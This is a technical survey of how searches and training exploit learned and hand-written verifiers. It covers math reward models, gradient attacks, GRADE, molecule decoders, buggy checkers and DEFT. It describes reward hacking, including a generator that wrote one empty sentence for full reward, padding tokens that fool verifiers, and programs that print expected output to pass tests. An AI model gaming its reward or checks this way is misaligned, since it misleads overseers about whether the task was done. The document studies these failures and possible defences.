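In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a language model to generate 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school-level problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right and trained a second language model to predict the label. To answer a new problem, they generated 100 solutions and returned the one the second model scored highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered in a single attempt.

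When Cobbe and colleagues used a learned verifier to choose among sampled solutions, accuracy rose until they sampled about 400 per problem, then fell. They suggest that larger searches find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The optimizer's curse cannot explain the fall by itself, because extra samples would still help if the highest-scoring solutions were the most likely to be right. On some problems, the highest-scoring solutions must have been right less often than those scored just below them.

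Their main precaution was to stop at 100 samples, which gave most of the benefit. They also chose the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. It presumably helps because correct solutions have the same answer, while incorrect solutions that the verifier ranks highly may not.

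In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used learned verifiers to score partial solutions. At each step, their search generates eight possible next steps for each of b partial solutions and keeps the b highest-scoring results. They compared this with sampling b complete solutions without a verifier and counted a problem as solved if at least one of the b solutions was right.

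On competition problems, the guided search led by 1 to 23 percentage points at b = 1, depending on the verifier and the difficulty, but trailed by 3 to 46 points at b = 32. The largest deficit was on problems of a difficulty missing from the training data. Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches with one type of verifier. In 77% to 89% of them, the search had at some step held partial solutions that could still have succeeded, but the verifier ranked them all too low to keep.

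This way of counting favours plain sampling because it assumes that someone can pick the right solution out of 32. An engineer with a test suite can do that, and would have done better without the learned verifier, even though the guided search wrote roughly eight times as many steps. Two simple changes that made the search rely less on the verifier both helped.

### Gradient search against a learned verifier

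In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and used gradients to search for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the average score. The extra tokens do not repair the flawed reasoning, so any increase in the score is an error.

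The search represents each extra token as probabilities over the vocabulary, much like the 24-number embedding, and takes 1,000 gradient steps. A growing penalty on spread-out probabilities pushes each position towards a single token, so the search ends at real text. Tiwari and colleagues then added the same text to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition. The table shows average scores with 100 extra tokens.

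| Verifier | 2024 solutions, before | 2024 solutions, after | 2025 solutions, before | 2025 solutions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

For the smallest verifier, gradient search behaved as the argument predicts. It found text made up largely of formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which worked almost as well on solutions not used in the search. A single extra token raised the score only to 0.289, but a single vector that could take any value in the embedding space raised it substantially. This fits the earlier point that a proxy is less reliable away from the corners where real text lies.

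Tiwari and colleagues also varied the tokens around the final text and found a wide peak in the score. By their measure, the high-scoring region was 2.2 times as large as the region around random tokens, so encouraging smoothness during training might not remove the peak.

The two larger verifiers were much more resistant. Tiwari and colleagues think Qwen was harder to exploit because it scores a solution by its lowest step score, so raising one step's score can lower another's. Ascent on a minimum got stuck in a similar way in the Gödel logic example. But a search that ends below its starting score has failed to optimise, so it is poor evidence that no high-scoring text exists. The sample was also only eight solutions, and Qwen's average score for unaltered flawed solutions was 0.658 in one set and 0.287 in the other.

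### Training a generator on the verifier's score

Qwen's resistance failed against a different optimiser. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's score as its only reward. This method samples solutions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it needs the verifier's scores but not its gradient.

With Qwen as the verifier, the average reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The model being trained had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so no step scored badly. With the smaller Skywork verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The model being trained was small and would probably find these problems hard under any reward, so the low accuracy matters less than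 the large rise in reward with so few correct answers.

To find out what features the Skywork verifier was rewarding, researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. They attribute the rest to content, but that content was probably not correct mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero.

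Some overestimates would do little harm in this kind of training. Shang and colleagues prove, in their simplified setting, that an output whose reward is below the generator's initial average will generally not become more likely. If that average is 0.25, giving a flawed solution 0.2 instead of 0 should matter little, but giving it 0.9 could make the generator produce it more often.

Tiwari and colleagues recommend training verifiers on adversarial examples and combining them with a check of the final answer, but they tested neither. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports a version of the first remedy, in which a verifier trains over several rounds against a generator rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. Fooling the verifier generally took more computation in later rounds. The evaluation used newly trained generators, and the paper notes that a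 more complete evaluation would include common attacks that use the verifier's gradient.

### Backpropagation through a reward model

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) passes the reward model's gradient into the generator. A language model chooses one discrete token at a time, and that choice has no useful gradient, so GRADE computes both a chosen token and a soft mixture of likely tokens. It then uses a straight-through estimator, in which the reward model scores the chosen tokens but the gradient is calculated through the mixture.

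Nel trained a 4-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The continuations were scored by a reward model that had been trained on 5,000 reviews and classified more than 90% of new ones correctly. After 250 training steps, continuations from the model trained with GRADE scored 0.763 on average, compared with 0.617 and 0.510 for two standard reinforcement learning methods that use only the reward model's scores.

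All of these scores come from the reward model whose score the training maximised, and Nel reports no judgement of the texts by people or by a separate classifier. Backpropagation clearly raised the reward model's score more than the other methods did, but the texts could be better reviews or better adversarial examples. Testing on new prompts doesn't show which, because the same reward model scored them.

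GRADE moved the generator further from the original model than the other methods did, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities) of about 10 to 12. If that figure is for a whole continuation and uses natural logarithms, a typical continuation was at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before training. The earlier bound multiplies the proxy's error rate by a ratio of this kind, so 90% accuracy on ordinary reviews doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the trained generator's continuations.

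GRADE can choose only from the 256 most likely tokens at each position, and its loss penalises departures from the original model. Both should keep the text closer to ordinary language than gradient ascent on an unconstrained input would.

### Molecules that fail to decode

Many chemistry programs write molecules as strings in SMILES, a notation with strict syntax. A short program can check whether a string describes a possible molecule. *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016) proposed searching an autoencoder's latent space for better molecules, and warned that the space might contain large "dead areas" where points decode to invalid strings. To address this, it used a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to each encoded molecule during training so that the decoder also learns to decode nearby points.

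This remedy works unevenly. *Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) added random noise to encoded molecules, up to half the standard deviation of the latent space, and then decoded them. The decoded molecules were valid 90.5% of the time for the paper's own model, and 44.4% and 32.6% of the time for two others. *GraViti* (2026) describes a latent space that works well near known molecules but yields many invalid ones when sampled more broadly. A second model, trained to propose latent points, raised validity to 89.7%.

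These tests used random points, so they do not measure how often gradient search fails. Gradient search moves in a consistent direction and may go further, which could make it fail more often. But for some decoders, even small random moves from a real molecule usually produced invalid outputs.

LIMO, a molecule generator, starts from many random latent points and follows the gradient of a trained proxy from each. It then decodes the end points and ranks the resulting molecules with the slower tools that the proxy imitates (*Technical report*, 2024). This ranking gives low scores to molecules that the proxy overrated, but it requires running the slower tools on every candidate.

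Another approach is to learn validity as well. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) trained a network to predict whether a latent point would decode to a valid molecule and used the prediction as a constraint. Its search did not use gradients. A search that followed the network's gradient would rely on a second proxy with its own errors.

Building the rule into the decoder is safer where possible. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* describes one such model, the Junction Tree VAE, which assembles molecules from a fixed set of fragments and always produces a valid structure. The molecules the search finds are therefore valid, though they may be less useful than predicted. A decoder for programs can likewise follow the language's grammar, but this does not ensure that a program passes its tests.

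### Hand-written verifiers with bugs

A search can also score highly against a hand-written verifier without solving the task. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote verifiers with deliberate bugs for answers to arithmetic problems, structured requests to software tools, and short Python functions. The arithmetic verifier took the first number in the text as the answer. The code verifier ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected result.

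Ray then generated wrong outputs designed to exploit such bugs. The verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of them. Ray chose both the bugs and the test cases, so these rates do not measure how common such bugs are in real systems.

The bugs were easy to exploit. One search tried variations on answer templates, guided only by the buggy arithmetic verifier's rewards. Its final average reward was 0.967, but the strict version accepted only 15.4% of its answers. When the strict version supplied the rewards, the average reward was 0.762 and the strict version accepted 76.2% of the answers. In a separate test, each of 100 searches needed at most four tries to find a wrong answer that the buggy verifier accepted.

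The result looks much like that of reinforcement learning against the Skywork verifier, but here the error is in the verifier itself, so a smoother function has no approximation error to reduce.

Bugs in a hand-written verifier are easier to repair than errors in a learned one, because each bug comes from particular lines of code. When Ray stopped the code verifier from accepting printed output, the share of wrong programs it accepted fell from 55% to 26%. Adding hidden tests reduced that to zero.

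Ray tested math-verify, an open-source checker, on 60 wrong answers, and it accepted ten. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether math-verify was wrong to accept them depends on the required format. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full test, compared with 90 for math-verify.

### Multiplying the smooth signal by the real verdict

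When the verifier is sound and takes little compute, the search can keep using it throughout. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this to generate tests for computer chips. A test is a pattern of input bits, and it detects a fault if the faulty circuit's output differs from that of a fault-free one. The verifier V therefore returns 1 if a simulation shows a difference and 0 otherwise.

The smooth signal f is an exact relaxation of the circuit, not a trained model. It replaces "a and b" with ab and "a or b" with a + b − ab. Like other relaxations, it can mislead a search at points between actual 0/1 input patterns. In one example from the paper, gradient ascent on a two-input circuit ends at (0.5, 0.5). That point can become (0, 0) or (1, 1), and neither detects the fault.

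DEFT stores one adjustable number per input bit. At each step it adds random noise to these numbers several times. Each draw gives a soft pattern z, with values between 0 and 1, and a hard pattern x, which is z rounded to bits. The main objective is

average of f(z) × V(x),

and its gradient treats the verdict as a constant:

average of V(x) × ∇f(z).

A rejected pattern contributes nothing to this gradient, however steep f is there. Since f is never above 1, the objective cannot exceed the probability that V accepts a sampled pattern. An objective of 0.9 therefore means that V accepts at least 90% of sampled patterns, which a proxy score of 0.9 does not guarantee by itself.

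The gate also makes the gradient exactly zero for any undetectable fault, so the search doesn't spend steps on it. Without the gate, the gradient can be nonzero even when the goal is impossible. For example, the statement "x and not x" is never true, but its smooth version x(1 − x) rises to 0.25 at x = 0.5. Ungated ascent would try to increase this value and might miss other faults that it could detect.

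The argument does not depend on f being exact or smooth, so the same gate could be applied to a learned proxy with scores between 0 and 1. But the gate would not correct the proxy's gradient, which at an accepted input may point towards inputs that V rejects. If the search moved that way, its samples would start to fail and stop contributing, so it would stall instead of continuing to raise the proxy's score on rejected inputs.

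Li and colleagues compared DEFT with a leading commercial tool on the hardest faults in 26 circuits, aiming to detect as many faults as possible with few patterns. DEFT used 1,298 patterns in total, 27% fewer than the commercial tool's 1,786. It needed fewer patterns on 23 circuits, the same number on one and slightly more on two. On one of those two, most of the faults were undetectable, so the main task was to prove that no pattern could detect them, which gradient search cannot do.

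They also tried the smooth signal without DEFT's sampling scheme. On one industrial circuit, it did about as well as the full method at first but failed on the last faults. This result supports the overall design but does not isolate the gate's effect, because the sampling also makes the smooth signal more accurate.

The gate's main cost appears when acceptances are rare. If V accepts a fraction p of the sampled patterns, the chance that K samples include no accepted pattern is

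(1 − p)^K.

If the verifier accepts each sample with a probability p of one in a million, all K = 1,000 samples are rejected 99.9% of the time, in which case the gradient is exactly zero. A 50% chance of at least one acceptance would take about 693,000 samples. The search therefore faces the same flat plateau that led people to use a smooth signal.

DEFT deals with this by adding an ungated term, the average of f(z), which has all the weight at the start and none at the end. The early search therefore follows only the smooth signal, and the gate can help later only if that search has reached a region where V accepts some samples. DEFT's signal is at least correct on every real pattern. With a learned proxy, the ungated phase would be ordinary search, which tends to end at adversarial optima, and switching to the gated term there would leave the search with no gradient.

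The gate is also less useful to someone who needs only one accepted input, such as an engineer looking for one program that passes its tests. Its gradient is zero until a sample passes, and by then the problem is solved. DEFT gains from continuing after that because a single pattern can detect many faults.
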